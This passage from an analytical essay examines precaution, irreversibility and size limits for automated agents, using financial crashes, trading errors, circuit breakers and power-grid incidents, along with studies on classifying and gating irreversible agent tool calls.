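An imaginative critic can also connect almost any action to ruin. The 2014 blog post describes a fusion experiment that would give the world cheap, clean energy but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a black hole that swallows the Earth. Its author would run the experiment. If ruin is infinitely bad, however, the expected harm is infinite whether the chance is one in a trillion or one in ten, so it can't be used to distinguish a remote danger from a serious one. Treating ruin as extremely but finitely bad avoids this problem. If ruin is a million times as bad as an action is good, the action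 is worthwhile when its chance of causing ruin is below about one in a million.

Taleb and colleagues reply that people can safely ignore far-fetched paths, such as scratching one's nose ending life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of disturbances that small. An agent has no comparable record. As a rule of thumb, n actions without a disaster rule out a risk above 3/n per action with 95% confidence. After 10,000 safe orders, an agent can rule out a risk above 0.03% per order, but a 0.03% risk would still mean a 95% chance of at least one disaster over the next 10,000. The record provides even less evidence about the safety of an order larger than any it contains.

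### Narrower versions

Philosophers have tried to keep the precautionary principle while excluding far-fetched dangers. Hopster observes that scholars who disagree on most other points in this debate agree that precaution is justified only when harm is a realistic possibility.

Stephen Gardiner built this requirement into the maximin rule, or planning for the worst case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he would apply maximin only when the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the decision-makers care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable results, and those results are realistic. The pension fund's agent has no reliable probability for a wave of selling, and automatic instructions make one realistic. On an ordinary day, the fund may also care little about finishing the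 sale by the close. If a crash would be unacceptable and not merely expensive, Gardiner's rule then favours smaller orders. The rule no longer applies if the company is about to collapse, because the fund then has much to gain by selling at once.

Steel objects in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to prevent a catastrophe, most other decision rules also recommend it, so Gardiner's rule helps little with real trade-offs.

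Steel's alternative lets people adjust how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is needed and what precaution follows. One version would restrict an activity if it could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Two tests keep the response in proportion. *Consistency* rules out any precaution that the same version of the principle also counts against. *Efficiency* favours the least costly of the remaining precautions.

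The consistency test gives different answers for markets and grids. A huge sell order could plausibly cause a crash through automatic selling, and on an ordinary day there is no comparable way for slower selling to cause one. The principle can therefore consistently support a cap on the order. But when a grid is failing and an agent has to disconnect some customers to save the rest, disconnecting too few is a well-understood cause of blackouts, so the same principle would count against a tight cap on disconnections. In the market case, efficiency might favour a limit of 500,000 shares a day over a ban on selling.

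Even Sunstein accepts a limited form of precaution. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. People tend to underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

These versions require a credible route to catastrophe, though not infinite harm. For most agents in markets and power grids, irreversible harm to people or companies is more plausible than ruin of the whole system. Markets have reopened after past crashes, and operators have restored power after large blackouts. P3 is therefore true, but it usually supports weighing irreversible harms heavily rather than refusing every risk.

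### The value of waiting

Irreversibility can be a reason to wait even when nobody fears ruin. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why in a 1974 paper, and Claude Henry did so separately that year.

Suppose an electricity company can install new control software on every home battery in a city. The software would save $10 million in each of two years. There is a 25% chance that it contains a fault, which would cause a $60 million blackout in the second year if the software were still installed. A laboratory test may reveal by the end of the first year whether the fault exists. The table shows the company's expected gain in millions of dollars, assuming it makes the best available choice in the second year.

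| Situation | Install now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company cannot remove the software; test gives an answer | 5 | 7.5 |
| Company cannot remove the software; no test | 5 | 0 |
| Company can remove the software; test gives an answer | 17.5 | 7.5 |

If the software is permanent, installing it now saves 20 but carries an expected loss of 15. If the company waits for the test, it has a 75% chance of learning that the software is safe and saving 10 in the second year. If it waited a year without a test, it would face the same expected loss for half the savings, so it would do better never to install the software than to install it then. If the company can remove the software, it should install it now, collect the first year's savings and remove it if the test finds the fault.

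Waiting is therefore worthwhile in this example only if information will arrive and the company cannot undo the installation. Arrow and Fisher called the benefit of keeping the choice open until the information arrives quasi-option value. Here it is $7.5 million, the difference between the value of waiting with a test and without one. It also lowers the risk the company should accept when the software is permanent. Without a test, the company should install now if the chance of a fault is below 33%, but if a test is coming, only if the chance is below 20%.

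This is a good argument for a temporary cap while researchers study a system, but a poor one for a permanent cap on a system that nobody will ever understand better, because waiting would bring no new information. Waiting also doesn't help if the company can learn only by acting. It could try the software in 1% of homes, which would reveal a fault in individual batteries but might miss one that appears only when all the batteries switch at once. If the company can install the software only this year, waiting is also irreversible.

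### Whether agents can tell what is reversible

To apply any of this, an agent has to know which of its actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 AI agent tools into five classes. The tools came from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside software.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
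|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 333 | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | A further action makes up for the change at a limited, knowable cost | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | Ask each time |
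| Irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | 115 | Never act alone |

A change can be undone only if the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

People may not agree on these classes. Sufi rated 148 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft list. Another 67 were more severe than the draft. This was one author's review, so it can't show which rating was right, but it suggests that the definitions leave much to judgement. Developers' safety labels for their own tools also implied a different class in 118 of the 481 cases that Waghmare and Sufi could compare.

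They then replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see when the software would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action by the agent. The software would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or changes data would have paused before 18. The software would have caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as a possible way for data to leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

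Their experiments on undoing actions are more relevant to complex systems, where other participants keep acting. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the edits kept that work, but when both had changed the same line, the merging software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In another experiment, deleting a database table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check against that state would not have detected the loss.

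*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. A person first records which tools can reverse the effects of others, and how much is lost in the reversal. The system searches these records for sequences of steps that would undo the proposed action, and scores each sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step. If no sequence scores at least 0.8, the system blocks the action.

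In simulated customer service for an airline, the system raised the average task scores of four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two strongest. Scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three industries. One model's score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213, perhaps because the system kept blocking legitimate returns and exchanges.

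Even the gains may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the undo information for one airline agent, so that the system blocked nearly every change, the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores also measure completed tasks, not prevented harm. A better list of undo steps might still help, but these tests do not show that agents benefit from checking reversibility rather than from doing less.

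Both projects assess whether an agent can reverse a tool call, which is easier than reversing the call's effects on other people. An agent can buy back the 4 million shares it sold, but this doesn't cancel the sales its order triggered or compensate the investors who sold at the bottom. It can delete a false message, but it can't erase readers' memories of it or the copies they have passed on.

No trade on a public exchange is restorable by Waghmare and Sufi's definition, because other traders see it and may act on it at once. A small trade may still be compensable. The pension fund's agent can estimate from its record what it would cost to buy back 100,000 shares, but not 4 million. The same tool could therefore be compensable for a small order and irreversible for a large one. A rule that set the boundary between the two at the largest order with a known cost of reversal would be an input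 cap.

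## Size limits and trading halts in financial markets

Financial markets have long restrained activity in two ways. Brokers and trading firms limit what one participant can do, for example by blocking any order above a set value. Exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt or slow trading for everyone once prices move by a set amount.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a fall in share prices. Journalists later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so selling it offsets losses on shares when the index falls. Fears of a Greek default had already pushed the index down about 3% that morning.

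The staffs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed what followed in a joint report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length. The company gave its order to a program set to sell at a target rate of 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

The program started at 2:32 p.m. Its first buyers included fast traders and other intermediaries, who buy from one participant and soon sell to another. Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade over four days, including the account on each side, and found that the intermediaries' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. The program was set to sell more than twelve times that many.

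Fast traders then began selling the contracts on, largely to one another. Regulators found that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program counted all these trades as volume. At 9%, they alone raised the amount it could sell by about 2,400 contracts, about twelve times as many as the fast traders had taken off the market. Marron (2010) blames the crash on this feedback between volume and selling in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

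By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the price had dropped by about 5% in less than five minutes. Buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's computers then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. This safeguard is meant to stop automatic sell orders from setting one another off. It triggers when they would move the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or a little over 0.5%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders were filled until an auction set a new starting price. The price then steadied and by 3:08 had recovered almost completely.

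The pause applied only to the futures contract, and some of the worst trading in individual shares came after it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### How much of the crash the order caused

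CME Group, the exchange that lists the E-mini, denied that the order was too large. In its *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), it described the order as a genuine hedge that made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume during its execution. But the day's volume was 5.7 million contracts, partly because of the crash. The order was 3.3% of the average daily volume in the month before.

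The US government later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. He had placed large sell orders away from the market price and cancelled them before anyone could accept them, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order at one-millisecond intervals and found that imbalances among orders so far from the market price had little or no relationship with later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Their data were consistent with the regulators' account, in which a large order met an unsettled market, and they could reproduce such a crash in a simulation without any bad news.

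Another explanation is that the link between two markets broke. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) presents what it calls suggestive evidence that this trading broke down before the crash. The seller could then reach only the buyers in the futures market. Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* describes the seller as a victim that lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, roughly 2% to 6% of the order's value, through poor prices.

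Accounts also differ on how aggressively the program traded. The data company Nanex argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the seller's trading records, found that half the program's orders were of that kind and the other half were orders to sell immediately.

The amount sold seems too small to explain the flash crash on its own. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) used a formula fitted to about 400,000 ordinary orders in US shares to estimate how far prices should have fallen in five crashes where the amount sold is known. For the flash crash, the formula gives a fall of 0.61%, but prices actually fell 5.12%. The square-root rule in the pension fund agent's model would give only about 0.13%.

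| Event | Sales as a share of an average day's volume | Predicted fall | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of October 1929 | 265% | 46% | 25% |
| Crash of October 1987 | 67% | 17% | 32% |
| One large sale three days after the 1987 crash | 2.3% | 6.3% | 22% |
| Société Générale's sales, January 2008 | 28% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Flash crash of May 2010 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 5.1% |

Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that speed accounts for much of the difference. The 2010 program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas two earlier orders of similar size had taken five and six hours. In one of their models, an order's temporary effect on the price is proportional to its speed, so selling 15 times faster than normal would turn 0.61% into about 9%, more than the actual fall. In 1929, bankers and the New York Fed helped to spread forced sales over five weeks, and prices fell by less than the formula predicts.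 Five events can't settle the matter, especially since they differed in many ways besides speed.

Selling pressure alone does not easily explain how the price moved. The program still had about 40,000 contracts left when trading resumed, and it sold them by about 2:51. The price rose during this time, even though the program was selling around 7,300 contracts a minute, compared with 2,600 before the pause. Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation is that traders first took the rapid selling as a sign that very bad news was coming, and bought again when none arrived. Whether or not it is right, the 9% cap let the program sell almost three times as fast just minutes after a crash.

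### Knight Capital and Citigroup

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital left old code on one of the computers that sent its orders to exchanges. The code could no longer recognise when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. According to Courthouse News, Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders and sent more than 4 million. In 45 minutes it traded over 397 million shares and ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, in 80 companies. Getting rid of its unwanted positions cost more than $460 million and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

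Knight needed a cap on the total size of its orders, because they averaged about 100 shares each and a cap on individual orders would not have stopped them. US rules already required a cap on the total. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that firms with direct access to exchanges must block orders that exceed preset limits on their total credit or capital. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit on its positions, but nothing enforced it. Knight's risk-monitoring tool could not stop the orders because, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, it was not connected to the system that sent them. The SEC also found that another system had sent staff 97 emails about the error, starting before the market opened, and that nobody acted on them.

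Citigroup had many more working controls when a trader in London made a mistake on 2 May 2022. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024), in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority explains why it fined the bank, records in detail what each control did.

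| What happened | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Fixed limits on single orders block some of it | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders after selling begins | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remain active until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sells before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

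The London desk had a fixed limit of $2 billion on a single order but none on the value of a whole basket, so 291 orders, each within the limit, went through even though they totalled $196 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a fixed basket limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole basket.

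London did have a softer version, a warning for baskets above $100 million that traders could override. It triggered, but because a price feed was down, it showed only that the basket's value was unavailable. The same missing data made another box show −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. A single window then listed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling, and the trader used one click to dismiss all those that could be overridden. A final window gave the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

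The most effective remaining protection was a limit on the speed of selling. A program split the orders into small pieces to sell over the whole day, so in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled them, Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the program. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million.

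Citigroup's case also shows that a limit can become too loose if nobody reviews it. One of the bank's controls suspended sales of a company's shares if their price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and did not review it for the next two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended only 8 orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days later.

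Citigroup's new $4 billion limit on baskets in London would catch another $444 billion mistake. But the limit is nearly three times what the bank sold during the 4% fall, and about 70 times what the trader meant to sell. It blocks absurdly large orders, but the bank must still judge whether a $3 billion order is safe at 9 a.m. on a public holiday.

### Halts for everyone

US regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Trading in all US shares now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. During the flash crash of May 2010, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, and the index fell by slightly less than that.

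A halt gives people time to find mistakes, arrange credit and decide whether they want to buy at the new price. But traders can anticipate it. Suppose the market is down 6.5% and the pension fund has to raise cash by the end of the day. If trading may be about to stop, the fund has a reason to sell at once, and so does everyone else in its position. Their sales can then cause the halt they feared, which economists call the magnet effect.

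Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) that something similar can happen without panic. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares, and continually adjust their debts as prices change. They can't adjust during a halt, when bad news could leave them owing more than they own, so they have to repay their debts before trading stops. The pessimists must then be willing to hold the shares, so the price drops to what the pessimists think they are worth.

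Suppose optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $90, and the price is normally an average weighted by each group's wealth. If the groups are equally wealthy, the price is $95, and an imminent halt lowers it to $90. As a halt becomes more likely, investors anticipate this drop, so the price falls before any halt occurs. If pessimists have only a tenth of the wealth, the normal price is $99, so the possible fall is $9 instead of $5. This is why, in the model, a circuit breaker increases volatility more when pessimists hold little of the wealth.

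The model leaves out the mistakes, missing information and credit shortages that halts are supposed to help with. It therefore shows a drawback of circuit breakers, but not whether that drawback outweighs the benefit.

### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on the first trading day of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day.

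The index hit both thresholds on that first day, 4 January. It was down 5% soon after 1:10 p.m., and when trading resumed it fell the other two percentage points in about six minutes. On 7 January the first halt came about 13 minutes after the market opened. After trading restarted, the index was down 7% within two minutes, so investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

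The second fall on each day was fast, as the magnet effect predicts. Investors who still wanted to sell after the 5% fall knew that a small further drop would close the market. Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 350 points, or about 4.5%, and triggered a half-hour halt. It fell another 200 points within half an hour of reopening, which closed the market for the day. Regulators then raised the thresholds and moved them further apart.

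But Chinese investors had other reasons to sell in January 2016. The currency was weakening, economic news was poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market also fell by about 5% on 11 January, after regulators had suspended the circuit breaker. The halts may have worsened the falls on the two days they were triggered, but investors already wanted to sell. Two episodes under one unusual rule are weak evidence against circuit breakers with wider gaps between thresholds, though they are better evidence against placing the final threshold so close to the first.

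### What other halts have done

After the flash crash, US regulators added trading pauses for individual shares. For most large companies, trades must now take place within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

These pauses were tested hardest on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds that day. Many were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices stay close to the value of the shares they hold only as long as traders can buy one and sell the other. With some funds or their shares paused, traders could not do this safely. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly lost more than 20% of its value, while another with the same holdings lost less than 8%. Menkveld and Yueshen's account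 of the 2010 flash crash also describes a seller cut off from buyers in a related market, but in 2015 the pauses themselves helped to separate the markets.

In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared individual trading pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with similar price moves that did not lead to a pause. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. Traders also changed their behaviour in anticipation of a pause.

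Market-wide halts returned in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and on 16 March it did so within about a second of the opening.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | S&P 500's loss at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The index never reached 13%, so there was no rush from one threshold to the next like the one that closed the Chinese market. In 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four days. It concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to calm the market without causing harm, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members were reviewing a system they helped to run, and they had only four halts to study. Nobody can observe how the same mornings would have gone without the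 halts. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates almost to zero on 15 March and announced much larger support on 23 March, the day the market reached its low, so it is difficult to credit the halts with the recovery.

European exchanges mostly halt trading in individual shares, often by switching to a short auction in which investors can still submit orders. In Spain, reaching a price limit triggers an auction lasting about five minutes. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no sign that traders there rushed to trade before the auction, in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007). In Taiwan, by contrast, a share that reached its daily limit could not trade beyond it until the next day. David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices there accelerated as they neared the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. The difference makes sense, since a trader who expects to trade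 again in five minutes has less reason to hurry than one who may have to wait overnight.

*Market Impacts of Circuit Breakers* (2020), a study from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, examined trading pauses on several European exchanges. Prices were less volatile after a pause than before, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. This is more favourable than the Nasdaq result. However, a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a pause begins when prices are moving unusually fast, and they would often have slowed down anyway.

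Even the five-second pause of 2010, the most celebrated success, may not have caused the recovery that followed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades in SPY had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark these trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and add that the pause may have allowed the feed to be corrected.

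### Which quantity an agent should limit

The Knight and Citigroup incidents are strong reasons for caps, but they have little to do with P1, the premise that an agent can't predict the effects of its large actions. Anyone at either firm could have predicted that the orders would be a disaster, but the firms hadn't meant to place them. Caps on total exposure protect against faulty code and typing errors however well an agent understands the market, which is a reason to have them even if P1 is false. The flash crash is closer to the pension fund's problem, because the seller placed its order deliberately and chose a pace that looked moderate.

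Knight's orders would have fallen within almost any limit on single orders, and most of Citigroup's fell within a generous one, so an agent's cap has to apply to the total of its actions.

The cap should also limit speed in fixed units, such as contracts per minute. If the 2010 program had spread its 75,000 contracts over five hours, like one of the earlier orders, it would have sold 250 a minute. It would then have sold about 3,400 contracts before the pause instead of 35,000, which is below the 6,000 that intermediaries were willing to hold at once. Other firms were selling too, so the crash might still have happened. The important quantity is how much other participants are prepared to take and keep. Trading volume is a poor measure of this when traders are rapidly passing the same contracts to one another.

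An agent can't see that quantity. Kirilenko and colleagues could measure it only because they had confidential records of every account. Displayed buy orders are a rough guide, but they can vanish within minutes, as they did in 2010, and displayed orders can be fake, as Sarao's were. A designer would have to estimate the market's capacity from past episodes and set a fixed limit well below it. The agent could lower the limit when buy orders become scarce, but should not raise it just because they look plentiful.

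Setting the limit as a percentage of an average day's volume avoids the feedback of 2010, but the right percentage may differ between markets. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that keeping below 5% or 10% of daily volume is reasonably safe in individual stocks but much less safe in very active markets. In their formula, selling a given percentage of daily volume has ten times the effect, relative to normal volatility, in a market with a thousand times as much trading. A 10% cap in an ordinary stock would then correspond to a 1% cap in index futures. The square-root rule implies no such difference, so a designer who is unsure which formula is right should test the cap in each market separately.

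An agent could also have a private circuit breaker, a rule to stop trading when the price has moved by a set amount since it began. Citigroup's control on individual shares worked this way. The 2010 program had no such rule, and a threshold of 1% or 2% would have stopped it early in the price drop. Other traders would have no reason to rush to trade before the rule took effect if they didn't know it existed. The risk is that the price keeps falling for other reasons while the agent waits with most of its shares unsold. Waiting would have saved money on 6 May 2010, when the price almost recovered within half an hour, but it could have been very expensive in October 1987 or March 2020.

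An exchange's halt can't replace these limits, because it responds to prices, and most of the damage in these cases came at prices that triggered no general halt. Knight nearly went bankrupt while the S&P 500 hardly moved, because Knight's errors were spread across about 150 companies and it was buying some shares while selling others. A halt also leaves the cause in place. In 2010 the program resumed after five seconds and sold faster than before. And if agents without a size limit expect a halt, they can all rush to finish trading before it. Limits on individual agents should weaken this magnet effect by preventing them from speeding up.

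The pension fund's sale of 4 million shares might trigger other investors' automatic sell instructions once the price is down 1%, but the exchange would not pause trading until the price had fallen about 5% within five minutes. By then, those investors would already have sold.

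## Size limits in power grids

A trading agent can't see how much selling a market will absorb. Grid operators have a similar problem with sudden losses of power, but they buy much of their reserve capacity in advance and know how many megawatts they have. They can therefore relate size limits directly to what the grid can withstand.

### How supply and demand set frequency

Grids store very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The generators in most power stations spin in step with one another, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If a power station fails, the others make up the shortfall at first from the energy in their spinning rotors, which slows the rotors and lowers the frequency. If a large customer disconnects, the rotors speed up and the frequency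 rises. If the frequency strays too far from its normal value, generators disconnect to prevent damage, and this can start a cascade of failures.

Engineers call the energy stored in the rotors inertia. Immediately after a loss of power P, the frequency changes at the rate

f₀P/(2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency and E is the stored energy. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, plans for a loss of 1,800 MW with 90 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy remaining, which gives a fall of 0.5 Hz per second. At that rate the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz, where automatic switches start to disconnect customers, in 2.4 seconds.

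Reserves have to act before then. They include batteries, power stations running below full output and customers who have agreed to use less. The fastest reserves respond automatically to a change in frequency.

### The largest-loss rule

Under the current policy of NESO, Britain's grid operator, the failure of any single unit must not push the frequency below 49.2 Hz. The biggest possible single loss is now 1,400 MW, according to Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event* (2026), a critical blog post. Britain's planning standards allow a single loss of up to 1,800 MW, and NESO is preparing for losses that large as new plants such as the Hinkley Point C nuclear station connect. Operators in continental Europe jointly hold 3,000 MW of their fastest reserve, enough to cover the simultaneous loss of two very large reactors.

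An operator can meet the rule by buying more reserve or by reducing the largest unit's output. *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) lists both among the operator's main tools. In spring 2020, when lockdowns reduced demand, Britain's operator paid the owner of the Sizewell B nuclear plant to run it at about half power.

This is a working footprint cap of the kind P4 describes. A power station can comply with it by reading its own meter, and the grid operator doesn't have to predict which plant will fail or why. Engineers can test the operator's crude model of inertia and reserves against every ordinary failure.

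The rule assumes that units fail separately. Grids have repeatedly lost many small units at once because the units reacted the same way to the same event.

### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

At 4:52 p.m. on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. The line's protection worked normally and the line was back in service within about 20 seconds, but the strike also set off several losses of generation. The operator's technical report gives the following figures.

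| Loss | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 |
| Steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant | 244 |
| Many small generators | about 500 |
| **Total within seconds** | **about 1,480** |
| Gas turbine at Little Barford, about a minute later | 210 |

The operator held about 1,000 MW of reserve, enough to replace the largest single unit then running. The frequency fell to 49.1 Hz and had begun to recover when the gas turbine stopped. The frequency then dropped to 48.8 Hz, 76 seconds after the lightning, and automatic switches cut off more than a million customers. Some had no power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

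The small generators had safety devices that disconnected them when the current shifted or its frequency changed quickly, because either change could mean their local network had separated from the main grid. Each was far too small for the largest-loss rule to matter, but together they lost twice as much power as the steam turbine.

Hornsea's owner corrected the wind farm's control software, and a national programme paid owners of small generators to make their safety devices less sensitive. The grid operator also began publishing an annual report on frequency risks, which the energy regulator must approve.

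That report still recommends against full protection from simultaneous losses. NESO estimated in 2025 that full cover would cost about £20 million a year but would sometimes require 3,000 MW of fast reserve, more than the market could supply. It proposed an extra 200 MW instead, at £3.2 million a year. It estimated that this would reduce the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7 years to once in 23.

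These estimates are fragile. NESO had estimated that large simultaneous losses occur once in 20 years, but after reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, it changed the estimate to once in 1.3 years. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), the regulator, Ofgem, declined to approve NESO's proposals and asked for better evidence, including on how NESO estimates probabilities. NESO has since defended the new figure as closer to its recent experience.

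### Germany's solar inverters

In Germany, engineers found a risky setting shared by many solar inverters before it caused a blackout. Inverters convert a panel's output to alternating current. From the mid-2000s, German rules required them to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means too much supply, so it helps if a few panels disconnect. But by 2011, inverters with this setting had a combined capacity of more than 9,000 MW. On a sunny day, a small rise in frequency could have removed far more power than the 3,000 MW that Europe's reserves were meant to cover.

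In November 2006 the European grid accidentally split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose well above 50.2 Hz.

In 2012 the government ordered the owners of more than 300,000 solar installations to change the setting. Their inverters now disconnect at various frequencies between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, so at 50.7 Hz they produce 20% less instead of nothing. Neither remedy made any installation smaller.

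### Data centres in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment tried to reconnect the line several times, causing six brief voltage drops in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, reports that this demand came from about 60 separate connections of between 2 and 85 MW each.

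Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the grid's voltage drops, and usually return to grid power within moments. But NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that many of them also counted the drops. After three within a minute, they stayed on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand. In the incident NERC reviewed, the third drop came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours.

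The grid absorbed the loss with little trouble, but NERC recommended that operators study how much demand a fault could remove, take data centres into account when setting automatic reconnection, and limit how fast large customers return to the grid.

A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. A conductor came loose on another Northern Virginia line, and 2,970 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid. The grid operator PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss it has experienced.

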